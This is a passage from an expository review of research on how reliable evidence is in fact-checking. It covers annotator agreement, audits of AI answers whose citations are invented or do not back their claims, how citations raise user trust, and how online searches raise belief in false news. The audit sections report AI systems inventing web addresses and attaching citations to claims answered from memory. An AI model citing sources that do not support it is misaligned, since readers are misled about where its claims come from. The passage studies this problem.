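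Annotators also overlooked gaps in the evidence when they chose the right label. When the researchers checked 227 examples, they found faults in about 20, but only four had the wrong label. In most of the faulty examples, the label was correct but the selected sentences were not enough to justify it. One likely reason is that people fill gaps with what they already know. For the claim "David Beckham was with United", an annotator may accept a sentence about Manchester United without noticing that the claim doesn't say which United it means.

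FEVER's annotators used its third label when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim, whereas someone reading ten retrieved paragraphs has to judge whether those paragraphs are enough. FEVER has no selected evidence for claims with this label, so its developers had to supply text to train their system. They tried random Wikipedia sentences and sentences from the page that best matched the claim. A random sentence is obviously not enough, but a good passage that lacks one date can easily look complete. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, a 2026 paper, argues that the way developers construct such examples determines what a system can be said to have learned from them. The same caution applies to people, since a person who recognises irrelevant text may still miss a gap in a relevant passage.

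### Evidence with one part removed

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested such gaps in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They took claims with sufficient evidence from FEVER and two other datasets and removed a sentence or phrase from the evidence. For example, one claim is that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001, but the evidence gives the date as 1 October 2011. Without the year, the evidence no longer refutes the claim. Other deletions make no difference. Evidence that describes *Vedam* as a "2010 Indian drama film" still supports the claim that it is a drama film after "Indian" is removed.

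Three annotators judged each of 3,000 such items. The majority judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 2,225 cases. In 692 cases they said that the missing part was irrelevant to the claim, and in 83 that the remaining text repeated the missing part. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. Three AI models all treated the remaining evidence as sufficient in 1,000 of the items, but the human majority judged it insufficient in 430 of those. More recent systems also have trouble with this judgement. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in one fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

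Ordinary verifiers probably wouldn't do as well as these annotators, who were trained and had passed a qualification test. The researchers also asked them specifically whether the evidence was sufficient without the removed part. Someone checking a claim after a search has to think of that question unprompted and work out from the claim what evidence is missing. Errors in the qualification test suggest that even candidates for this job found it hard to keep common knowledge and assumptions out of their answers. The kappa of 0.81 measures agreement, not accuracy. The majority vote was the reference answer, so three people who filled the same gap with the same assumption would have counted as correct.

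### Claims based on real questions

Agreement was much lower when the claims came from questions that people had typed into a search engine. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the dataset AmbiFC, for which crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions into claims. Other workers then read sections of a relevant Wikipedia page and decided whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. If either of the first two readers found evidence in a section, three more people read it.

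Kappa was only 0.36 overall and 0.52 for the introductions of articles, which tend to contain more of the relevant information. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low agreement. The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 pieces of work and found that annotators had failed to follow the guidelines in 3.2 per cent of them. The table shows which labels people disagreed about. The last column is an estimate of how the disagreements would have split if people had chosen labels at random, in the same proportions as the dataset's final labels.

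| Conflicting labels | Number | Share of disagreements | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and neutral | 20,366 | 54% | 60% |
| Refuted and neutral | 10,778 | 29% | 28% |
| Supported and refuted | 6,248 | 17% | 12% |

In 83 per cent of these disagreements, one person thought that the section settled the claim and another thought that it did not. This would be the most common kind of disagreement even if people labelled at random, because about 62 per cent of sections were neutral. The counts therefore don't show that people are unusually bad at judging sufficiency. Outright contradictions were, if anything, more common than chance would predict. The "neutral" label covers irrelevant sections as well as partial evidence, so some of the disputes were about relevance.

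Some of the contradictions came from the claims themselves. About 15 per cent of claims had both supporting and refuting sections, often because the answer depended on the place or the time. A claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States, and a passage about either country seems to settle it. In addition, 23.1 per cent of the sections that refuted a claim also contained a sentence that supported it, so a reader who stopped at the first relevant sentence could easily reach the wrong verdict.

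### Doubt and disagreement

When asked, people can often tell which cases are unclear. *VeriTrail* (2025), which introduced a method for checking AI-generated text against its source documents, had human annotators check claims against news articles. They could answer "inconclusive" and also report that they were unsure. Their agreement, measured by alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), fell to 0.38 on claims about which at least one annotator was unsure. The paper compares this with the later version of AmbiFC, where alpha was 0.55 when annotators were certain and 0.21 when they were not.

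An annotator's doubt is a useful sign that others may disagree, but a form that accepts only "true" or "false" doesn't record it. Doubt alone doesn't show its cause, which may be a gap in the evidence, an ambiguous claim or difficult text.

Agreement varied widely across these projects, which differed in the claims they used and in what they asked people to do.

| Source | What annotators decided | Agreement |
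|---|---|---|
| Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues | Whether Wikipedia supports the claim, refutes it or lacks enough information | κ = 0.68 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Whether evidence is still sufficient after a specific part has gone | κ = 0.81 |
| Thorne, Glockner and colleagues | Whether a section supports a claim based on a real question, refutes it or is neutral | κ = 0.36 |
| *VeriTrail* | Whether articles settle a claim, in cases where someone was unsure | α = 0.38 |

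Much of the difference probably comes from how the claims were written. FEVER's workers started from Wikipedia sentences, so the evidence in Wikipedia often uses similar words. People who type a question into a search engine haven't seen the text that will answer it, so their wording matches it less closely. Training may matter too. *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese dataset with the same three labels as FEVER, reached a kappa of 0.79 with a small team of university workers whom the researchers trained until they could do the task independently.

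*VERISCORE* (2024), a paper on measuring the factual accuracy of long AI answers, examined why its annotators disagreed about nine items. Sometimes one of them had made a simple mistake, such as misreading a name. In other cases they interpreted the wording differently (the claim said "can" and the evidence said "could"), or the claim was long and complex. In the remaining cases, the evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and one annotator made the necessary inference while another missed it. Nine items are too few to show how common each cause is, but indirect support makes a "not enough information" label especially hard to interpret, because the label doesn't show whether the person who chose it correctly noticed a gap or missed an inference.

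Judging each passage separately can also miss evidence that is sufficient only in combination. For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a dataset for testing automatic fact-checkers, annotators collected about five pieces of evidence for each claim and recorded whether each piece was sufficient by itself. This is a good way to identify a passage that settles a claim alone, but some claims require more than one. For example, one FEVER claim says that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another describes that county as the country's most populous. An annotator who judged the two pages separately would correctly mark each as insufficient, although together they prove the claim. About 12 per cent of FEVER's claims needed evidence from more than one page.

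## Citations that do not support the AI answer they accompany

The people who labelled evidence for datasets such as FEVER had the text in front of them, but readers of an AI answer often see only a small number after a sentence, which links to a web page. They have to open the page to find out whether it supports the sentence (citation support). The page may never have existed, may not contain the claim, or may contradict it.

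### How often citations fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI systems gave when answering research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Depending on the system, between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent of addresses were invented. Including pages that had once existed but were now offline, between 5.4 and 18.5 per cent of addresses did not work.

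Eight of the systems were language models with web search. The other two were deep research agents, which search in several steps and write long reports. The agents invented 10.7 per cent of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8 per cent for the other systems. The agents' combined rate is high mainly because Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of their addresses. It gave about 113 per question and invented 13.3 per cent of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 per question and invented 3.5 per cent, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

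Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could be too high, because a real page that went offline before the archive saved it would also count as invented. The audit didn't test whether working addresses led to pages that supported the answers.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, compared AI answers with the pages they cited. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They downloaded the cited pages and had another language model score each citing sentence from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reflected its source. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6 per cent scored 1 or 2, which counted as a failure. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 12.3 to 44.9 per cent.

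In most of these failures, the cited page did not support the claim at all. Partial distortions, such as omitting an important qualification or reversing the direction of a claim, were much less common. This suggests that pages without the claim are a bigger problem than pages that contradict it, although the 30.6 per cent figure does not separate the two.

The same audit judged whether each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog may be good enough for a cooking question but not for a medical one. On this test, 27.1 per cent of citations failed. Models that did well on one test often did badly on the other. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0 per cent of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3 per cent. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 per cent. A third test was whether a page's purpose, such as advertising, fitted the question. The published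 figures imply that about 53 per cent of citations failed at least one of the three tests.

The language model's scores agreed well with human judgements (kappa 0.79 to 0.88), but the researchers could download only 58 per cent of the cited pages. Forums were missing especially often because many block automated downloads. Seo and colleagues therefore describe their failure rates as lower bounds. That is plausible for unsuitable sources but less clear for faithfulness, since some models that cited many blogs were among the most faithful. A faithful sentence could also look unsupported if the cited page had changed or downloaded incompletely.

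Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, studied a less visible problem, in which a model answers from what it learned in training but attaches a citation anyway. They changed a fact, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it must have remembered it. Across six small open models, this happened for between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims they could test. The rate depended on how they changed the date, and for one model it was 4.6 per cent for shifts of two to five years and 16.3 per cent for shifts of more than a century.

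In this experiment, the cited passage contradicted the remembered claim because the researchers had altered the passage. In normal use, a reader who opened the cited passage might find that it does support the claim. But that support is weaker evidence if the model chose the passage because it matched an answer the model had already written.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
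| Rao and colleagues | The address does not work and the archive has no copy (invented) | 3.0 to 13.3% of addresses |
| Rao and colleagues | The address does not work but the archive has a copy (offline) | 0 to 6.6% of addresses |
| Seo and colleagues | The sentence does not reflect the page, usually because the page does not back the claim | 30.6% of citations (12.3 to 44.9% by model) |
| Seo and colleagues | The type of source does not suit the subject | 27.1% of citations |
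| Abbas and colleagues | The model repeats a fact that the passages no longer contain | 1.2 to 15.7% of claims tested |

Seo and colleagues scored only pages they could download, so their 30.6 per cent leaves out invented addresses. If 5 per cent of addresses were invented and 30.6 per cent of the remaining citations were unfaithful, about 34 per cent of all citations would fail to support their sentences. This figure is rough because the audits used different models and questions. Neither audit covers the newest systems.

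### What an unopened citation is worth

Answers in Seo and colleagues' audit had about 11 citations on average. At a failure rate of 30.6 per cent, three or four citations in an average answer would misrepresent their sources. A reader who checked one at random would still find no problem about 69 per cent of the time.

A citation that the reader does not open can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 70 per cent of a model's claims are true and that every claim has a citation. Suppose also that the cited page supports 80 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones, or 68 per cent of all claims. Because true and false claims are equally likely to have a citation, seeing one gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's belief that a claim is true should stay at 70 per cent.

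If a reader opens the page and it backs the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.40, or 2, and belief should rise to about 82 per cent. If the page does not back it, the ratio is 0.20/0.60, or a third, and belief should fall to about 44 per cent.

In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, between 89 and 100 per cent of claims drawn from the model's memory had a citation, about the same as for claims drawn from the passages. These results suggest that readers who don't open a citation cannot tell from its presence whether the model used the source.

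### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked ten questions of their own choice, which ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one citation or five, and could reveal a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

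The researchers, not ChatGPT, supplied the citations. They entered each answer into Google and used the top results, which they called valid citations. A "valid" citation therefore matched the answer in a search but did not necessarily support it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 saw these results and 87 saw web addresses chosen at random from those found for other participants' questions.

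| Citations shown | Average trust (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

Participants trusted answers significantly more when they came with citations, but five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one did. The increases were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT produced the answers in the same way for every group, so better answers probably don't explain the extra trust.

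Ding and colleagues then estimated the effect of random citations, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics:

change in trust = 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (citation is random)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. A valid citation therefore adds about 0.39 points, while a random one adds 0.394 − 0.268, or about 0.13. The gain from a random citation could easily be chance, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is roughly 0.1 given the group sizes. The researchers nevertheless conclude that even random citations raise trust.

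The formula also fits the group averages poorly. It predicts that answers with citations, valid and random combined, score about 0.28 points higher on average than answers without them, but the actual difference is 0.41. The adjustments for participants' characteristics might explain some of this discrepancy.

The analysis also treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If 30 per cent of the variation in ratings came from differences between people, the standard errors would be almost twice as large. The overall gain from citations would still be 2.3 times its standard error, but the difference between valid and random citations would be only 1.6 times its standard error. The evidence that citations raise trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that valid citations raise it more than random ones.

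*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered US experiment in which links raised trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong or invented. Trust fell when the AI's confidence was shown, whether that confidence was high or low.

Neither result shows how well people distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants asked their own questions, and the researchers measured trust but did not score the answers for accuracy. In Li and Aral's experiment, a general fall in trust after uncertainty markings could make people reject more wrong answers, more correct answers or both.

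In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of people's decisions and found that people relied too much on an AI search tool when it gave incorrect information. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped them detect errors and made their decisions more accurate. This is consistent with Li and Aral's finding, because a marking can make people more cautious overall and also help them see where caution is needed.

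### How rarely people check

Ding and colleagues recorded when participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its address. Participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 per cent), and this rate did not change noticeably over the ten questions. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42 per cent) did so at least once.

Of the people shown five citations, 58 per cent checked at least once, compared with 25 per cent of those shown one. Five citations may seem more worth investigating, but it is also easier to move the mouse over one of them by accident. Seeing an address takes much less work than reading the page, so people probably read the sources for fewer than 9.8 per cent of answers.

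People would probably click on sources at a different rate in another setting. In the earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked more than twice as often. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study had little reason to check the sources, because wrong answers had no consequences, and they may already have known some of the answers.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people checked the answers they already doubted. But participants rated each answer after they had the chance to check it, so seeing an unconvincing web address may also have caused the doubt.

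When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.38). The researchers conclude that random citations, once checked, earned no more trust than no citations. However, the test statistic implies that true average trust after checking could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher than without citations. That range includes the 0.13-point gain estimated for random citations in general, so the result does not establish that checking removed the gain.

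Ding and colleagues also expected people to trust the chatbot less after discovering a random citation, but ratings of later answers did not change significantly. Participants may not have recognised the web address as irrelevant, or they may have regarded it as a single mistake.

### What votes for AI answers show

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied citations in a more natural setting. On its public website, people sent a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and could vote for the better answer. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

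For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split the answers into claims and label each cited page. The page could support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant to it. They then tested whether the number of citations of each kind was related to the votes, using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. With one kind of citation, the model is:

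P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βx))

Here a and b are the general strengths of the two AI models, and x is the standardized difference in the number of such citations between their answers. The coefficient β measures how strongly that difference is related to the vote. If β is 0, the citations do not affect the prediction.

| Kind of citation | Coefficient (β) | Chance of winning against an equally strong model when x = 1 |
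|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Contradicting | Not significant | No clear difference from 50% |

Answers with more irrelevant citations therefore tended to win almost as strongly as answers with more supporting ones. One unit of x is a step on the converted scale, and a step may represent a different number of citations in each row, so the result does not mean that an irrelevant citation counts nearly as much as a supporting one.

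The result for contradicting citations is also hard to interpret. Voters may not have noticed the contradictions, or may have noticed them but cared more about other things. If contradictions were as uncommon as Seo and colleagues' audit suggests, the sample may also have been too small to detect an effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis shows only correlations. The strengths a and b adjust for some models being better than others overall, but not for differences between one model's answers. For example, a more thorough search could produce both a better answer and more citations, including irrelevant ones. Longer answers also tended to win (β = 0.334), and they have room for more citations.

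The labels add further uncertainty. The labelling model was told to use "irrelevant" only for claims completely unrelated to the page, and it had no label for a page that covers the right subject but lacks the claim. Among the citations labelled irrelevant, the researchers found loosely related sources and claims that differed slightly from their source. Some of these pages may have been partial evidence, and a voter who opened one could reasonably have found it useful.

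Votes also reflect preferences, which may have little to do with accuracy. Only about a fifth of the questions were requests for a specific fact, and the rest included requests for recommendations, analysis and creative writing. On 100 votes that were not ties, experts agreed with the voters 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random voting. This is equivalent to a kappa of 0.36, the same as the agreement on AmbiFC's claims from real search questions.

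Voters' preferences about sources also differed from Seo and colleagues' standard of suitability. Answers won slightly more often when they cited social media or community sites and blogs, and slightly less often when they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles can be too broad for a specific question or too out of date for recent news. These preferences matter beyond the website if developers use such votes to train models.

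### What happens when people open the source

If people don't open a citation, we can't tell whether they would have misjudged it. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, six people decided whether to adopt a chatbot's answers to unfamiliar quiz questions. They could press a "View Source" button but could not search elsewhere. The source either directly supported the answer or was clearly unrelated to it.

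Participants adopted the AI's answer 58 per cent of the time after opening a matching source, and 16 per cent of the time after opening an unrelated one. This suggests that people can recognise an obviously unrelated page once they see it. Participants opened the source for 70 per cent of answers that began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30 per cent of other answers.

Six participants are too few for firm conclusions, and the published averages are hard to reconcile. Participants adopted about 55 per cent of answers with unrelated sources, counting both opened and unopened sources. Since they adopted so few after opening the source, they must have adopted nearly every answer whose unrelated source they left closed. The same calculation shows that they adopted only about 62 per cent of answers whose matching source they left closed. The two rates should be similar, because people who had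 not opened a source should have had no way of knowing whether it matched.

The pilot also used the kind of mismatch that is easiest to recognise. In their audit, Seo and colleagues checked whether a page supported a particular sentence, and a page can be on the right subject without doing so. Readers can notice this only by comparing the sentence with the page in detail, as FEVER's annotators did, and even they sometimes missed gaps.

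Rejecting an answer because its source is unrelated can also be a mistake. Sohn and colleagues made half of the chatbot's answers correct. If half of the answers with unrelated sources were correct too, and participants knew nothing else about the questions, rejecting 84 per cent of those answers would have made them right only half the time. They would have rejected most of the wrong answers but also most of the correct ones. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, passages that did not answer the question also led people to reject correct answers.

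## Search results that are false or one-sided

Unlike an irrelevant page, a false or one-sided page gives a verifier a reason to reach the wrong verdict. Verifiers can come across such pages by following the advice of social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice in the United States between November 2019 and November 2021. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false stories.

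### How the experiments worked

Each day, the researchers picked the most popular recent article from each of five groups of news sites. Two groups were mainstream (liberal and conservative), and three were low-quality (liberal, conservative and without a clear political leaning). In most of the experiments, participants read the articles within two or three days of publication, before fact-checking organisations were likely to have covered them. They rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible for them to determine. "Misleading" included claims that took evidence out of context or omitted some of it, so one-sided articles could also be rated misleading.

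In the first experiment, 3,006 people each saw three articles. The researchers randomly assigned people either to search for evidence before judging the articles or to judge them without a prompt to search. Only 13 of the articles were false or misleading, so the main result comes from the 1,748 people who judged at least one of those 13.

In the second experiment, 1,010 people judged a false article before and after searching. The third repeated this with new people at least three months after the same articles came out, when more fact-checks might have been available. The fourth used articles about COVID-19. The fifth again compared separate groups, and a browser plug-in recorded what the searchers saw.

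### Who decided which articles were false

The researchers could not wait for published fact-checks, so they paid professional fact-checkers from national news organisations to judge the articles at about the same time as the participants did. Usually five fact-checkers judged each article, and the researchers treated the most common verdict as correct.

The fact-checkers often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.42, compared with 0.68 for the annotators of FEVER, who worked from Wikipedia, so some participants who were marked wrong about an article agreed with one or two of the professionals. The researchers repeated the analysis using only false articles whose label would stay the same if any one fact-checker switched verdict. The effect of searching was in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they checked. It was also weaker for the articles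 that fact-checkers most agreed were false. Some of the measured harm may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement about borderline articles.

### The effect on false and true stories

In the first experiment, searching raised the share of false articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19 per cent. This implies a rise from about 30 to about 36 per cent. On a seven-point scale of truthfulness, ratings rose by only 0.16 points, which was not significant.

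| Experiment | Comparison | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3 | As in 2, at least three months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
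| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with plug-in | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while 5.8 per cent of those who had called it true changed to false. However, the three before-and-after experiments had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so some of the change could come from thinking about the article again.

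The first and fifth experiments avoid this problem by comparing separate groups, but in the fifth, 62 per cent of the people told to search dropped out, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The researchers attribute this to a plug-in that was harder to use. They found no meaningful differences between the remaining participants in each group on the characteristics they measured, but the groups could still have differed in other ways.

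The instructions may also have affected the results by leading some people to rely on poor pages. The researchers told participants to look for the best evidence available but, if they found none from a source they trusted, to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". The researchers tested different wordings in a sixth experiment and found similar effects.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, so it seems to have made them more willing to accept articles in general. If people in the first experiment who did not search rated 60 per cent of true articles as true, searching would have raised that rate to 67 per cent and the rate for false articles from 30 to 36 per cent. Discrimination (d') would barely have changed, from 0.78 to 0.81, while the criterion (c) would have fallen from 0.14 to −0.04.

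Whether searching helps overall therefore depends on what share of the articles are true. If accepting a false article is as bad as failing to accept a true one, searching does more good than harm when more than 44 per cent of the articles are true, based on the first experiment's figures, or more than 77 per cent, based on the second's. Aslett and colleagues note that most people read far more true news than false. But if people search only when an article seems doubtful, the articles they check will include a larger share of false ones than the news they read overall.

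Searching raised belief in true articles mainly when they came from low-quality sites. In the first experiment, it raised belief in these articles by 10.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for true articles from mainstream sites. In the before-and-after experiments, it did not significantly raise belief in true mainstream articles. This may be because people believed 65 to 80 per cent of them even without searching, which left less room for improvement.

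### What the searchers saw

In the fifth experiment, the plug-in saved the top ten Google results if the participant stayed on the results page for at least five seconds. It captured results for about three-quarters of the searchers' judgements of false articles. The participants whose results it captured were more liberal than the other searchers and reported higher digital literacy.

The researchers rated the search results using scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. The score applies to the whole site, so a result can be rated unreliable even if it is accurate, or reliable even if it is mistaken.

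Of the people who searched for information about a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15 per cent of those who searched about a true article. The effect of searching on belief varied with the quality of the results. When at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, searchers were significantly more likely than non-searchers to believe the false article, by 0.29 standard deviations. When every link came from a site that scored above 85, the difference was only 0.01 standard deviations. When all the searchers were divided into four equal groups by the average quality of their results, the effect was significant only in the two groups with the lowest average quality.

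This pattern is weaker evidence than the main finding. Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned people to search, so the instruction to search probably caused the higher belief in false stories, but they did not randomly assign who saw poor results, which depended on what people typed. Someone who already believed an article might have copied its headline into Google, received poor results and rated the article as true without the results influencing that rating. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot infer causation from this comparison.

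Even searchers who saw only highly rated sites were about as likely as non-searchers to believe the false articles. Reliable sites may not yet have reported anything that contradicts a new story, so their pages may be irrelevant or contain only partial evidence.

### How a query leads into a data void

A data void is a search query for which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones rank high. New false stories are especially likely to produce one. Low-quality sites often copy each other's articles and use distinctive phrases that mainstream outlets avoid, sometimes to attract searches. Fact-checks may appear only days or weeks later, if at all.

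One of the false articles in the fifth experiment claimed that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause an "engineered famine". Of the participants' searches that included "engineered famine", 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered". The sites that promoted the story also used the word "engineered".

Copying a whole headline or web address into a search engine has a similar effect. About 9 per cent of the queries about false articles were the exact headline or address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other queries. Part of the gap arises because the searches returned the original article, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57 and 18 per cent. People with lower digital literacy copied headlines and addresses more often.

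However, exact copying was too rare to explain most of the unreliable results. These rates imply that about 26 per cent of all queries returned an unreliable site, and that almost three-quarters of those queries were not exact copies. Many of them may still have contained a telltale phrase, as the searches for "engineered famine" did.

Copied stories are persuasive because they look like independent confirmation. Suppose a reader thinks a story has a 30 per cent chance of being true, then finds a second site reporting the same thing. If the reader assumes that a search would turn up a matching report 80 per cent of the time for a true story and 8 per cent of the time for a false one, the likelihood ratio is 10 and belief rises to 81 per cent. But if unreliable sites copy each other so often that a search would turn up a match 40 per cent of the time for a false story, the ratio is only 2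 and belief should rise to 46 per cent. If the reader learns that the second report is a copy that would have appeared whether or not the story was true, belief should stay at 30 per cent.

### Later evidence on searching

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed search records from the fifth experiment, using 765 queries from people who reached a definite verdict on a false article. People who recognised that the article was false made more queries on average than those who believed it (1.82 compared with 1.53), and their results came from slightly more reliable sites (average NewsGuard score 87.3 compared with 82.9). Their queries also shared fewer words with the headline, and this overlap decreased as they continued to search, whereas it stayed high among people who believed the article.

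The researchers conclude that the problem is how people search, not searching itself. Their reanalysis covered only people who had searched, so it cannot show that a well-worded search is better than no search. Cause and effect are also unclear, as in Aslett and colleagues' analysis of result quality, because people who already doubt an article may be more willing to search again with different wording.

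Elsweiler and colleagues then had 200 people use a search engine to check a newly published false article, and gave some of them search tips. Of the 200, 59.2 per cent recognised that the article was false, 31.3 per cent believed it and the rest could not decide. No group judged the article without searching, so the experiment does not test Aslett and colleagues' main result.

*Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) compared students' verdicts before and after a search. Searching raised the share who judged true news correctly to about 88 per cent, but made no significant difference for false news, which 96 per cent had already recognised. A search may have less effect on false stories that almost everyone can spot than on the borderline articles that Aslett and colleagues' fact-checkers often disagreed about.

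### When the researchers choose the results

To find out whether misleading results cause wrong verdicts, researchers have to control what people see. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students whether each of ten medical treatments helped, did not help or had inconclusive evidence. According to Cochrane Reviews, which combine the results of clinical studies, five of the treatments work, such as melatonin for jet lag, and five do not, such as cinnamon for diabetes.

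Each student answered for two treatments without any search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten results and could open any of them but could not run another search. Either eight or two of the ten results were correct, and the rest were wrong. The highest-ranked correct result was in first or third place. The design was balanced, so different students saw the same treatment under different conditions.

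| Results shown | Place of first correct result | Correct verdict | Opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Eight correct, two wrong | First | 70% | 6% |
| Eight correct, two wrong | Third | 59% | 13% |
| Two correct, eight wrong | First | 23% | 35% |
| Two correct, eight wrong | Third | 23% | 41% |

Mostly correct results raised students' accuracy from 43 to 65 per cent on average, and mostly wrong results lowered it to 23 per cent. Random guessing among the three answers would have given 33 per cent. The mostly wrong results mainly shifted students from correct verdicts to the opposite ones. Their use of "inconclusive" changed little, from 37 per cent of the time without results to between 36 and 42 per cent with mostly wrong ones.

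Knowing the treatment well helped only a little. When results were mostly wrong, students who said they knew it well were right 34 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the others. Students opened more pages before correct verdicts than before harmful ones (3.7 versus 3.0), but this does not show that reading more made them more accurate.

Mostly wrong search results reduced accuracy more for treatments that don't work than for those that do. When the published figures for each treatment are averaged, accuracy fell from 38 to 10 per cent for ineffective treatments and from 48 to 37 per cent for effective ones. Pogacar and colleagues found that people tended to say that treatments help, which may make them more likely to believe a false claim that a treatment works than a false claim that it doesn't. The materials may also have contributed to the difference, because the researchers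 had trouble finding enough pages that called some treatments unhelpful and filled the gaps with pages about side effects. As a result, some of the pages counted as wrong for effective treatments did not address whether the treatment worked.

Real search results can be this one-sided. In an earlier study that Pogacar and colleagues cite, about 81 per cent of a major search engine's top ten results for questions about treatments said the treatment helped, and only 7 per cent said it did not. Someone who looks up a useless treatment could easily see a page much like the mostly wrong ones in the experiment.

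The averages also give a break-even point. Let q be the share of searches that return mostly correct results, and suppose that the rest return mostly wrong ones:

0.65q + 0.23(1 − q) = 0.43

The students would have done better without the search engine if fewer than about 48 per cent of searches (q = 0.20/0.42) had returned mostly correct results. Real results are often more evenly mixed than either kind of page in the experiment, so this figure applies only to the experiment's extreme conditions.

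### Position, snippets and AI summaries

When most results were correct, accuracy was 11 points higher if the first result was correct than if the first correct result was in third place, but with only 60 students this difference was not significant (p = 0.16). When most results (eight) were wrong, moving a correct result to the top made no difference to accuracy.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) describes a featured snippet as an extract from a web page that the search engine highlights at the top of the results. Elsweiler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which inaccurate snippets significantly affected people's judgements of credibility. A reader who finds an answer in a snippet may not open any page, and so may never see the evidence against that answer.

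AI summaries now often appear in the same place. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics, with either no AI summary or one that emphasised benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those whose summary emphasised benefits became more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those whose summary emphasised harms became less favourable by 0.27.

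Xu and colleagues found that a summary at the top of the page had a stronger effect on attitudes than one in the middle. The difference was significant for summaries about harms (0.17 standard deviations) but not for those about benefits (0.10). Position did not significantly affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The study measured attitudes to debated questions, so its results show how far a one-sided summary can move opinion but not how often it leads to a wrong verdict.

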